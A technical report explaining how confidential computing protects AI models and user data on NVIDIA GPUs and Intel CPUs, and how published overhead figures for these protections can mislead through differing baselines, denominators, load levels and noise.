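# The measured performance cost of confidential computing for AI training and inference

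## What confidential mode protects and where data crosses a boundary

Confidential computing lets people run software on someone else's machine without the operator being able to read their data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a program has to decrypt the data to compute on it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator cannot read or change without detection. TEEs began on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in a server. NVIDIA extended them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI, first in its Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and then in Blackwell (B200 and B300).

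Both the users of an AI service and the model's developer have secrets to protect. Users' prompts may contain medical records or source code, and the developer owns the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that on an unprotected server both prompts and weights are in plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips. Protecting this data takes time because processors have to encrypt and decrypt it, copy some of it an extra time and do without certain shortcuts. The added time depends on where and how often data and commands leave protected hardware.

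### The adversary

Confidential mode is meant to protect data from the machine's operator and from anyone who has broken into the operator's systems. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs NVIDIA's sparsely documented design by intercepting communications on an H100 server. It assumes an attacker who controls the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them). Such an attacker can record or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or detach the GPU and assign it to another virtual machine. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe connector that joins the GPU to the CPU.

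Confidential mode does not stop an operator from switching the machine off, or protect against someone who opens a chip package and probes the circuits inside. Researchers also keep finding flaws in what it does cover. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on both of the main CPU technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. A break on the CPU side also undermines the GPU's protection, because the GPU is configured from the CPU side. Performance studies mostly set these weaknesses aside. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, assume the protection holds and measure only its effect on performance.

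### Confidential VMs and process enclaves

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey by Wang and Oswald (2024), compares the two scales at which CPU makers offer protection. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. The programmer splits the application into a trusted part, called an enclave, and an untrusted remainder, and the enclave does not have to rely on the operating system around it. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Existing software does not need to be split, but the user has to trust more code, because the guest operating system and everything installed on it are inside the protected area. Everything a user must trust is called the trusted computing base. A smaller one generally has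 fewer places for a flaw, but Wang and Oswald warn against ranking designs by size alone.

Each confidential VM has its own temporary encryption key. An engine in the CPU's memory controller uses this key to encrypt what the VM writes to the server's memory chips and decrypt what it reads back, so the data are in plaintext only inside the CPU package. Most of the measurements concern NVIDIA's confidential mode, a GPU setting that works only with a confidential VM. SGX matters for performance mainly when the model runs on the CPU.

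### How a GPU joins the protected area

The CPU initially blocks every device, including the GPU, from reading a confidential VM's private memory. Unlike a disk, which can store ciphertext, a GPU has to compute on the decrypted data, so the VM needs a secure channel to the GPU and proof that the GPU is genuine.

Gu and colleagues trace how the hardware and driver set up confidential mode. An administrator turns it on with a setting that takes effect at the next reset, after which the GPU boots only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM and a control processor on the GPU then agree on a shared secret, which they use to derive separate keys for different engines and directions of traffic. On an H100, the engines that copy data account for 32 keys. A firewall on the GPU blocks access from the host. To test it, Gu and colleagues imitated an attacker and read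 every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally controls an H100. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields do.

The last step is attestation. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip, and a verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU accepts work only after the user or the attestation software marks it as ready. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

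### How a language model answers a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) divide the model's work on a request into two phases. In prefill, the model does a large amount of arithmetic to process the whole prompt at once and produce the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it.

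Every new token also depends on all the earlier ones. The server keeps the intermediate results for the earlier tokens in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each request needs its own.

A decode step for a single user uses a GPU inefficiently because the chip spends most of the step fetching weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Servers therefore batch requests, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for every request in the batch. The number of requests being served at once, called the concurrency, largely determines the batch size.

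The CPU must send the GPU a command, called a kernel launch, for each function the GPU runs. (A "kernel" here is a GPU function, not the kernel of an operating system.) According to Verma and Drean, each prefill, decode or training step takes hundreds to thousands of launches. NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, can reduce that number with a CUDA graph, which is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with one command.

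Users notice two delays. Time to first token runs from a request's arrival to its first output token and consists mostly of prefill, plus any time the request spends waiting in a queue. Time per output token, also called inter-token latency, is the average delay between later tokens. An answer of *n* tokens therefore takes roughly

time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per output token.

If the first token took half a second and each later token took 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take about 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on decode. A small delay at every token can therefore matter more to a user than a large one-time delay.

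### The path of one request

When a user sends a prompt to a model on a confidential server, the user's software checks the attestation report, then encrypts the prompt so that only the confidential VM can decrypt it. The host's network card and hypervisor handle only ciphertext. Inside the VM, the CPU decrypts the prompt and turns it into tokens. The first boundary is CPU memory, where the memory controller encrypts whatever the CPU writes before it reaches the memory chips.

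The tokens then cross the PCIe link to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the tokens with AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering, and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a region of unprotected memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine on the GPU collects the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. The two sides also keep matching message counters, so decryption fails if an attacker records a message and resends it later. The model's weights took the same route when the server loaded the model. A newer scheme, TEE-IO, would let the GPU exchange data with the VM directly, without a bounce buffer.

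Commands also cross the PCIe link, and they are much smaller and more frequent than transfers of weights. Each command that launches a function on the GPU specifies the function, its arguments and how the GPU should divide the work. Confidential mode has to hide this information from the host, but NVIDIA has not published exactly how. Asad and Grunseid describe every launch as crossing an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, the chip's control processor. Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, while launches go mostly through closed-source code outside the kernel. They call their account of the launch path "reasoned speculation". On either account, launches need cryptographic protection that they do not need in normal mode.

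Commands are also only partly protected. Gu and colleagues found that calls from the driver to the control processor have encrypted contents but plaintext headers. A hostile host could read the headers to track when calls occur, or alter them to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls.

When a model is too large for one GPU, data also crosses a boundary between GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results at every layer, typically with an all-reduce, which sums the data and gives each GPU the total. This traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes describe a Hopper mode called Protected PCIe, in which eight GPUs and the four switches between them join one confidential VM. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. A reply in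 *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic, but adds that an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment to decode the proprietary link.

Blackwell has encryption hardware on the link itself, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the same forum. The software came later than the chips, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per confidential VM. It has since added support for up to eight with encrypted NVLink.

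After the GPU produces the first token, a copy engine encrypts it and sends it through a bounce buffer to the VM, which decrypts it. Each decode step repeats this exchange, with the VM sending small control data and launches to the GPU and receiving one token per request. The VM turns the tokens into text and encrypts the text for the user. The KV cache normally stays in GPU memory throughout.

| Place or link | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
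|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Commands over PCIe | Contents protected, some metadata exposed | Same design, less independent study |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall |
| GPU cores | Plaintext | Plaintext |

### GPU memory is fenced off, not encrypted

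Published accounts disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts GPU memory. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost on CPUs and GPUs, states that Blackwell's B100 chips "introduce HBM memory and NVLINK encryption". The study could not test this because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also write that data and weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of the boundaries that confidential mode encrypts omits GPU memory.

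NVIDIA's documents, by contrast, suggest that HBM is not encrypted. Its release notes specify encryption between the GPU and its external memory chips for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, but the B200 entry doesn't mention it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU, with decryption on arrival. They refer once to keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may explain some of the confusion, but they describe no mechanism for encrypting HBM.

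Independent work mostly agrees. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory before the GPU can process them, though they tested only an H100. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of model weights, covers both generations and describes HBM as access-controlled, with the weights stored in plaintext. Verma and Drean, whose company serves models in confidential mode, describe the same arrangement. The B200 and B300 therefore very likely do not encrypt their HBM, although part of the evidence for these chips is what NVIDIA's notes omit.

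The GPU protects data in its memory with access control instead of encryption. Most of this memory forms a protected region that the host cannot read. The units that compute on data in this region cannot reach memory outside it, and copy engines encrypt data before carrying it out. The GPU overwrites protected memory when software frees it. This design fits the threat model because a probe on a circuit board cannot reach memory inside the package, and NVIDIA does not claim to stop attackers who open the package. A model also reads its weights from HBM on every pass, and according to *CloakLM*, encrypting each of those reads would slow the GPU prohibitively.

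### Work inside the chip and traffic that leaves it

A matrix multiplication on a confidential GPU reads plaintext weights from HBM and writes plaintext results back, so it involves no encryption, whatever the matrix size. Verma and Drean summarize this as "GPU math is free". Confidential mode adds work when something enters or leaves the chip: a prompt, a returned token, a kernel launch or, on Blackwell, a partial result sent to another GPU. On a CPU, by contrast, main memory is outside the package, so every read of the weights from memory crosses the protected boundary.

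Two jobs with the same amount of arithmetic can therefore slow down by very different amounts in confidential mode. Prefill on a long prompt gives the GPU a lot of computation per command. Decode for a single user runs many small functions, each of which may need its own launch, and sends a token back across the PCIe link at every step.

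## What an overhead figure compares and how it can mislead

The overhead of a single job on a single server can come out as several different percentages, even when nobody has made a mistake. An overhead compares two runs, and the people doing the measuring choose the runs, the workload and the formula. For throughput, the number of tokens or requests a server completes per second, the usual definition is

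overhead = (throughput off − throughput on) / throughput off

where "off" and "on" refer to confidential mode. For a delay, it is

overhead = (delay on − delay off) / delay off.

Both formulas divide by the unprotected figure. A server that falls from 1,000 to 900 tokens per second has an overhead of 10%, and so does one whose time to first token rises from 500 to 550 milliseconds.

### Dividing by a different number

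Even with these definitions, the same slowdown gives different percentages for delay and throughput. If every token takes twice as long, the delay overhead is 100%, but the server loses only 50% of its throughput. In general, a delay overhead of *d* corresponds to a throughput overhead of about *d* / (1 + *d*). The difference is negligible for a 3% delay overhead, which corresponds to a 2.9% throughput overhead, but it grows with the slowdown. When Verma and Drean sent single requests to the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, the delay between tokens rose by 118%, while decode throughput fell by 48%, compared with the 54% that the formula predicts.

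Some papers also divide the throughput difference by the confidential figure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. Their abstract states that total throughput "drops by 17.7% and 21.1%", which most readers would take as the share lost. Their method section, however, gives the formula as (off − on) / on. Their raw numbers make it possible to calculate both versions:

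| Model | Off (tokens/s) | On (tokens/s) | Difference | Difference ÷ on | Difference ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,458.65 | 1,239.26 | 219.39 | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 993.80 | 820.31 | 173.49 | 21.1% | 17.5% |

The larger percentages give the number of extra servers an operator needs to keep the same output. Running Mistral-7B in confidential mode takes 17.7% more servers, because each one produces 15.0% less.

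*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. It reports 45–70% higher throughput in normal mode than in confidential mode, which means that confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%. It also reports 20–30% lower latency in normal mode, which means that confidential mode increased latency by 25–43%. Using confidential mode as the baseline therefore made the throughput loss look larger and the latency increase look smaller.

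Asad and Grunseid mix the two conventions in one paper. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, throughput on their B200 fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They report the overhead as "about 50%", which is the added time per token. The throughput loss is 33%. Their figures of 35 to 39% for SGLang, a rival program, are throughput losses. vLLM therefore lost a slightly smaller share of its throughput than SGLang, but a reader comparing the reported figures would conclude the opposite.

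### The baseline

The unprotected run can be on bare metal, meaning directly on the server without a virtual machine, or in an ordinary VM. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports both comparisons for a language model running on CPUs. Intel's TDX reduced performance by 5.51–10.68% relative to bare metal but by only 3.02–7.01% relative to an ordinary VM, because the first comparison also includes the overhead of virtualization. The second range is the relevant one for cloud customers, who would usually be renting a VM anyway, while the first applies to a hospital that currently runs models directly on its own servers.

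Most GPU studies compare against an ordinary VM. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, ran all their tests on an H100 inside VMs. They fixed the CPU's clock speed and tied each VM to the processor cores nearest the GPU, so that neither would vary between runs.

Another possible baseline is the same VM with only the GPU's setting changed. This would separate the GPU's share of the overhead from that of encrypting CPU memory. It is hard to arrange because, according to Yang and colleagues, a GPU attached to a TDX VM has to be in confidential mode to work properly. Asad and Grunseid call the GPU setting the only variable in their summary, but according to their method section, the VM also changed from ordinary to confidential. Verma and Drean also changed both. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA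 Hopper GPUs*, describe only turning "TEE mode" on and off on the GPU, which leaves the state of the VM unclear. NVIDIA is similarly brief about its own B300 benchmark, describing the baseline as a VM with confidential computing off.

The baseline may itself be a confidential VM. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system that adds protection for individual programs inside a confidential VM. They set out to confirm "negligible overhead" for language models on an H200, and the overhead is negligible compared with an ordinary confidential VM. Between an unprotected VM and a confidential one, they measured throughput differences of 62.8% for a batch of one and 35.0% for a batch of 64.

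Those percentages also appear to use the wrong denominator. For the batch of 64, Schambach and colleagues report a 35.2% longer delay between tokens, which should cut throughput by about 26%, but they report a 35.0% loss. The near match between the two reported figures suggests that they divided the throughput difference by the confidential throughput instead of the baseline. If so, the actual losses were about 39% and 26%.

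Software settings are part of the baseline as well. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, served the model Qwen3.6-27B with vLLM on a B300. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it is still copying out the results of the last one. This helps in normal mode but hurts in confidential mode, so Yin and Wang also tried turning it off:

| vLLM setting | Off (tokens/s) | On (tokens/s) |
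|---|---|---|
| Default | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Overlap turned off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

With the default setting, confidential mode is 21.5% slower. With overlap turned off in both modes, it is only 1.2% slower, and Yin and Wang conclude that the slowdown "essentially vanishes". But an operator who doesn't need protection would keep the faster default, and the best confidential result in the table is 9.2% slower than that. The 9.2% figure is therefore closer to the performance a buyer would give up, though the 1.2% figure is useful for finding the cause of the slowdown.

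The overhead percentage can also rise while confidential performance improves, if the unprotected baseline improves more. Yin and Wang measured the delay when a server has to copy a stored KV cache back from CPU memory to the GPU. Confidential mode lengthened the time to first token by 43% on an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, and by 131% on a B300. The B300's absolute delay was still shorter by a factor of 1.74, but its unprotected delay was shorter by a much larger factor.

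### The load on the server

A throughput test can hide the overhead of confidential mode if the server receives fewer requests than it can handle, because the extra work fits into time the server would otherwise spend waiting. Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a minute in normal mode and 70 in confidential mode. If 50 arrive each minute, it completes 50 in either mode, and the measured throughput overhead is zero. Throughput differs only when more than 70 arrive each minute.

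Overhead can look small when the request rate is low. Yin and Wang ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a B300 with requests capped at 1.19 per second, and throughput fell 1.1%, from 1,193 tokens per second in normal mode to 1,180 in confidential mode. They explain that the connection between the VM and the GPU was idle most of the time. When they measured generation without a cap, other models on the same kind of GPU lost between 13.0% and 27.6%. The 1.1% figure fairly describes a lightly used server, but an operator can't use it to work out how many GPUs to buy.

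A test at a fixed request rate can still show the cost. Wang and colleagues sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, and throughput still fell, which suggests that the confidential server was not keeping up. They also ran closed-loop tests, in which a new request starts as soon as an earlier one finishes, keeping the number in progress constant. Raising that number until throughput levels off measures the server's capacity in each mode.

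Delay figures become unreliable when a server is near its limit. With 32 requests in progress, Qwen3-30B-A3B's median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, more than seven times the 2.9 seconds in normal mode. With 40 or 50 requests, the gap was only 9.7%. At 32, the confidential server had reached its limit and requests were queuing, while the unprotected server still had spare capacity. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result at 32 as unrepresentative, though the delay would still be a serious problem for an operator who planned to run at exactly that load.

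### The time window

Benchmarks also differ in which part of a run they count. For Qwen3.6-27B on one B300, Yin and Wang report a 13% loss averaged over a whole run, from 3,302 to 2,873 tokens per second. They also report a 26% loss, from 5,070 to 3,729, for only the warm steady state, after the server has started up and filled its batch.

Overhead looks smaller when the measurement includes start-up work that takes about as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. If a job spends 50 seconds warming up in either mode and then generates text for 50 seconds in normal mode or 68 in confidential mode, the steady-state throughput loss is 26%. Over the whole run, which goes from 100 seconds to 118, the loss is 15%. Yin and Wang explain the gap between their two figures this way, but they also changed the configuration between the tests, so the time window may not account for all of it. The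 steady-state number is the better guide for a service that runs for weeks, and the whole-run number is better for a ten-minute job that has to start its own server.

### Noise and negative overheads

Repeated runs of the same test give slightly different results, which matters a lot when the overhead is only a few percent. Asad and Grunseid served the model MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s with 1,024 input tokens, 2,048 output tokens and 32 requests at once. Two of their tables include this test, each with a single run in each mode, and they give overheads of 4.8% and 1.1%. Asad and Grunseid then ran the test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and compared the medians. This gave overheads of 3.6% and 2.8%, and they settled on about 3%.

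The overhead is noisier than either throughput figure because it combines the random variation of both. Asad and Grunseid found a standard deviation of just under 2% in each mode. At 2%, an overhead calculated from one run in each mode would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points (2 × √2), so a single pair of runs isn't enough to distinguish an overhead of 1% from one of 4%.

Many published figures come from single runs. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once in each mode. Yin and Wang had limited time with the B300 and describe their main results on it as single measurements, meant to support only claims about large effects. The smallest headline difference they are willing to interpret is 13%. By that standard, the 1.1% loss for GPT-OSS-120B is too small to mean much, and the light load is a separate reason to discount it.

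Noise can make confidential mode appear faster than normal mode. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B on an H100 produced 2.4822 tokens per second in confidential mode and 2.4789 in normal mode, an overhead of −0.13%. In a footnote, they attribute this to "precision loss". Ordinary variation between runs is a much more likely cause. Rounding of the printed figures can't explain the difference, because they have four decimal places and differ in the third. The result is good evidence that the overhead in this test was small, but it doesn't show that it was zero.

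Removing outliers can hide a different part of the overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* leaves out about 0.64% of the per-token delays in one comparison and attributes the scatter to variability in memory encryption. This makes typical delays easier to compare, but if encryption causes the occasional slow token, those tokens are part of the overhead and would matter to a service that promises a maximum delay.

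### GPUs left in a bad state

A problem with the GPU can also persist from one test to the next. Asad and Grunseid found that after several programs had used a confidential GPU at once, it could get stuck appearing 100% busy while running more slowly and drawing more power. An early test in this condition gave an overhead of 16% for a workload whose actual overhead was 2%. After that, they rebooted before every measurement.

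Power use helps identify the fault. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a GPU slowed by confidential mode itself usually drew less power because it spent more time waiting for data or commands. They treat the stale state as a measurement error rather than overhead from protection. That seems right for a benchmark, but operators don't normally reboot between customers' jobs, and nobody has published how often the problem occurs in regular service.

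### Why the usual timers and profilers fail

The CPU usually queues work for the GPU and moves on, so the CPU's clock shows when it queued a function, not when the GPU ran it. To time the GPU's work, programmers place markers called CUDA events in the queue and measure the time between them. This no longer works in confidential mode. NVIDIA (2025) labels the result "Inaccurate. Not recommended" in its operations guide for confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid warn that the elapsed time can even be negative. They explain that the restriction is deliberate because precise timings could help an attacker work out secrets.

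Bad timings can also slow down the model itself. Many serving programs include an autotuner, which times several versions of a GPU function and picks the fastest. If the timings are unreliable, it may pick a slow version, and the confidential run then actually takes longer. Asad and Grunseid replaced the event timers with the GPU's global timer, a clock that functions running on the GPU can read directly. NVIDIA's benchmark uses software with the same fix.

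For timing the whole benchmark, the simplest replacement is an ordinary clock and a long test. Yin and Wang recorded 96,000 matrix multiplications in one CUDA graph, so the CPU was not involved between the start and the end. The job took 7,029 milliseconds in normal mode and 7,038 in confidential mode. Small errors in timing the start and finish hardly matter over seven seconds.

Confidential mode also limits profilers, which record what the GPU is doing at each moment. According to NVIDIA, the H100's confidential mode disables all performance counters to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. Asad and Grunseid could still start NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. The profiler still recorded programs' calls to the operating system, which helped them locate delays in sending commands to the GPU.

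The H100 also has a developer mode, CC-DevTools, that permits profiling. Yang and colleagues used it to measure where time goes, so their measurements come from a GPU with weaker restrictions than a customer's would have. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that the debug mode needed for detailed tracing adds overhead of its own. They used traced runs only to find the sources of delay, and took their throughput figures from runs without tracing.

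### Who does the measuring

Many of these authors have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Some of Schambach's co-authors work for Scontain, which makes the software they tested, or for the cloud provider STACKIT. Yin and Wang work for Phala, a confidential computing company, and Supermicro lent them servers. Zhu and colleagues' study came from Phala and the GPU provider io.net, which also helped fund it. *Confidential LLM Inference* comes from ETH Zurich, and Yang and colleagues' paper comes from the University of Virginia.

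Sellers of confidential computing want the overhead to look small, while sellers of improvements benefit from a large overhead that their work then removes. Both motives can influence the choice of workload without anyone falsifying a number. Some sellers have published unfavorable results, though. Tinfoil reported token delays that more than doubled. Hang Yin of Phala co-wrote both the 2024 study, which put the overhead below 7% for most typical queries on Hopper, and the 2026 study, which found losses of 13–27% on Blackwell. The best safeguard is to report raw throughput with confidential computing on and off, along with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

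### Checking a published figure

- Find the throughput in both modes and divide the difference by the unprotected figure. If the source gives only an increase in delay, *d* / (1 + *d*) gives a rough throughput loss.
- Identify the unprotected system. It may be bare metal, an ordinary VM or something already confidential, and it may not be using its own fastest settings.
- Look for the request rate or concurrency. A small throughput loss means little if the unprotected server was partly idle, and a huge rise in time to first token may only mean that one server had begun to queue.
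- See whether the average includes start-up, and whether the intended use would too.
- Unless the authors repeated the runs, treat a difference of two or three percentage points as too small to distinguish from zero.
- Check that the timings came from an ordinary clock or the GPU's global timer, on a freshly booted machine in full confidential mode.
- Find out what the authors sell, and whether the software they tested includes fixes that a customer could actually install.

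## Running language models on CPUs inside encrypted memory

A language model can run on a CPU entirely inside a TEE, either a confidential VM or an SGX enclave. Without a GPU, the weights need no bounce buffer and no kernel launches cross a PCIe link. The main slowdown comes from reading memory. A CPU's caches hold only a small part of a language model, so the processor has to fetch and decrypt nearly all the weights at every decode step. Meta's Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, so each step reads about 14 gigabytes.

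*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) measured how much TDX slows memory access on an Intel Xeon and how much SEV-SNP slows it on an AMD EPYC. A random read took 16 nanoseconds longer on both. For programs that only read, peak bandwidth fell by 10.0% under TDX and 3.9% under SEV-SNP. A decode step that only streamed weights from memory would lose about that much throughput, and a step that also does a lot of arithmetic should lose less.

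Confidential VMs also have the overhead of any virtual machine. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations. In a VM it translates twice, first with the guest operating system's tables and then with a second set that maps the VM's memory onto the host's. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and every miss requires additional memory reads. The VM also sometimes has to hand control to the hypervisor, such as when a core goes idle.

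### Llama 2 on a single processor

The most detailed measurements come from *Confidential LLM Inference*, by a team at ETH Zurich that received hardware and other support from Intel. The team ran Llama 2 on two servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors (Emerald Rapids). Each server had two processors, with 32 cores each in the smaller server and 60 each in the larger one. The team compared several inference programs without protection and chose the fastest, Intel's extension for PyTorch (IPEX), which gave a strong baseline for the protected runs. vLLM was 50% slower.

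The main test used Llama 2 7B on one socket of the smaller server, with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The team measured throughput with six requests at once, keeping four candidate continuations for each, and measured delay with one request at a time. They stored the weights in either bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight, or int8, which takes one. The ranges below cover both formats and both measures.

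| Protected or virtualized system | Baseline | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | Bare metal | 1.82–5.38% |
| TDX | Ordinary VM | 3.02–7.01% |
| TDX | Bare metal | 5.51–10.68% |
| SGX | Bare metal | 4.80–6.15% |

The virtualization and TDX overheads don't add up exactly at the ends of the ranges because the test with the highest virtualization overhead was not the one with the highest TDX overhead.

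SGX has about the same overhead relative to bare metal as TDX has relative to a VM. An SGX enclave runs directly on the host, without a second translation of addresses, so the similar overhead suggests that the protection itself slows the model by about the same amount in both designs. SGX is harder to use, though. The model ran on Gramine, a small library that stands in for an operating system inside the enclave and intercepts the program's requests for files and other services. Some of those requests have to leave the enclave, which requires saving its state and clearing caches, and any request that Gramine only partly supports can become very slow.

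Switching from bfloat16 to int8 nearly halved the delay per token but left throughput about the same. TDX's throughput overhead fell, which the team attributes to moving less data and translating fewer addresses. But its delay overhead rose, because protecting each memory access and translating its address took up a larger share of the shorter step. Every configuration on one socket still produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, the study's estimate of the time an average person takes to read a word.

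The team timed each part of the model under TDX. The decoder blocks, the network's repeated layers, took 99.9% of the run time. Within them, the normalization steps had the largest percentage overheads, but they made up only 3% of a block's time and their timings were noisy. Most of the added time was in self-attention and in one of the large multiplications that follow it. Both move a lot of data, which is consistent with memory encryption being a main cause of the overhead.

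The team also tested five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and measured overheads of 3.1–13.1%. They describe this as consistent with the Llama 2 results, although the top of the range is somewhat higher.

### Two sockets and misplaced memory

When the model ran across both sockets of the smaller server, TDX's overhead rose to 12.11–23.81%. Each socket has its own memory, which its cores read faster than the other socket's. This arrangement is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA), and each processor with its nearby memory is a NUMA node. A well-configured program puts the weights a core needs in the memory closest to that core.

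The team configured the hypervisor to bind each part of the VM's memory to a particular socket, but the TDX driver did not apply the bindings. More reads then had to cross the link between the sockets, where the processor also encrypts and checks confidential data. With Llama 2 70B, which the team spread over both sockets, TDX was considerably slower than an ordinary VM with correctly bound memory, especially in delay per token, though faster than an ordinary VM with no binding. The 70B model also missed the 200-millisecond target.

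Page size also affected performance. Operating systems manage memory in blocks called pages, and the TLB holds one translation per page. The 14 gigabytes of weights in Llama 2 7B take up about 3.4 million pages of the standard 4 kilobytes, about 6,700 pages of 2 megabytes, or 14 pages of 1 gigabyte, so larger pages lead to far fewer TLB misses. The team reserved 1-gigabyte pages for TDX, but it used 2-megabyte pages instead. To measure the effect, they ran ordinary VMs across two sockets with each of these two sizes, and the smaller pages added 3.19–5.20% overhead.

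Encryption accounts for less than half of the 12–24% overhead. Compared with an ordinary VM that also used 2-megabyte pages, TDX added 4–10% on two sockets, not much more than on one. The rest came from the smaller pages and from running a VM across two sockets. An operator who moves from a well-tuned bare-metal server to TDX would see the full 12–24%.

Sub-NUMA clustering, an Intel setting that divides a single socket into several NUMA nodes, is meant to speed up machine learning by keeping data closer to the cores. The TDX and SGX drivers did not support the smaller nodes and placed memory badly, so turning the setting on raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. The team turned it off for its other tests. Across two sockets, SGX had an overhead of up to 230%, which must be an increase in time because throughput cannot fall by more than 100%. SGX presented all the memory to the program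 as one NUMA node, so all the data could end up in one socket's memory while half the cores were on the other socket.

Most of these losses are software faults that updates could remove without changing the encryption. In the paper on *CONFBENCH*, a tool for comparing confidential VMs, De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues at first found consistently high overheads on their TDX server. A firmware update from Intel then made some runs up to ten times faster. TDX benchmarks should therefore state their firmware and driver versions, and poor results from 2023 or 2024 may no longer apply.

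### More arithmetic for each byte

Encryption adds work for each byte the processor reads from memory. If the processor does more arithmetic on each byte, encryption takes a smaller share of the total time. Batching requests reduces this share because the processor does 64 times as much arithmetic on each weight it decrypts for a batch of 64 as it does for a single request.

The ETH team measured TDX's throughput overhead relative to bare metal as the batch grew, using one socket of the larger server with 128 input and 128 output tokens. With int8 weights, the overhead fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch of 64. With bfloat16, it fell from 7–10% to 4–7% at a batch of about 512, where throughput stopped rising, though the lowest overhead was 2%, at a batch of 64. The overhead in delay per token showed no such clear trend. The team measured it on two sockets, where larger batches also increased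 the encrypted traffic between the sockets.

With 64 requests at once, lengthening the input to 2,048 tokens reduced TDX's overhead, as larger batches had. Beyond that length the overhead rose again because of the KV cache. Llama 2 7B stores about half a megabyte in this cache for every token, so 64 requests of 2,048 tokens fill about 69 gigabytes, roughly five times the size of the weights. The processor has to read the cache at each decode step, and batching doesn't reduce these reads because each request has its own cache. Decoding becomes limited by memory again, TLB misses increase, and the overhead returns to about the level of a small batch.

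Performance also depends on Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits in each core that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. With bfloat16 weights and small batches, AMX made the model only 1–4% faster because the cores were mostly waiting for data from memory. With large batches, the gain rose to hundreds of percent.

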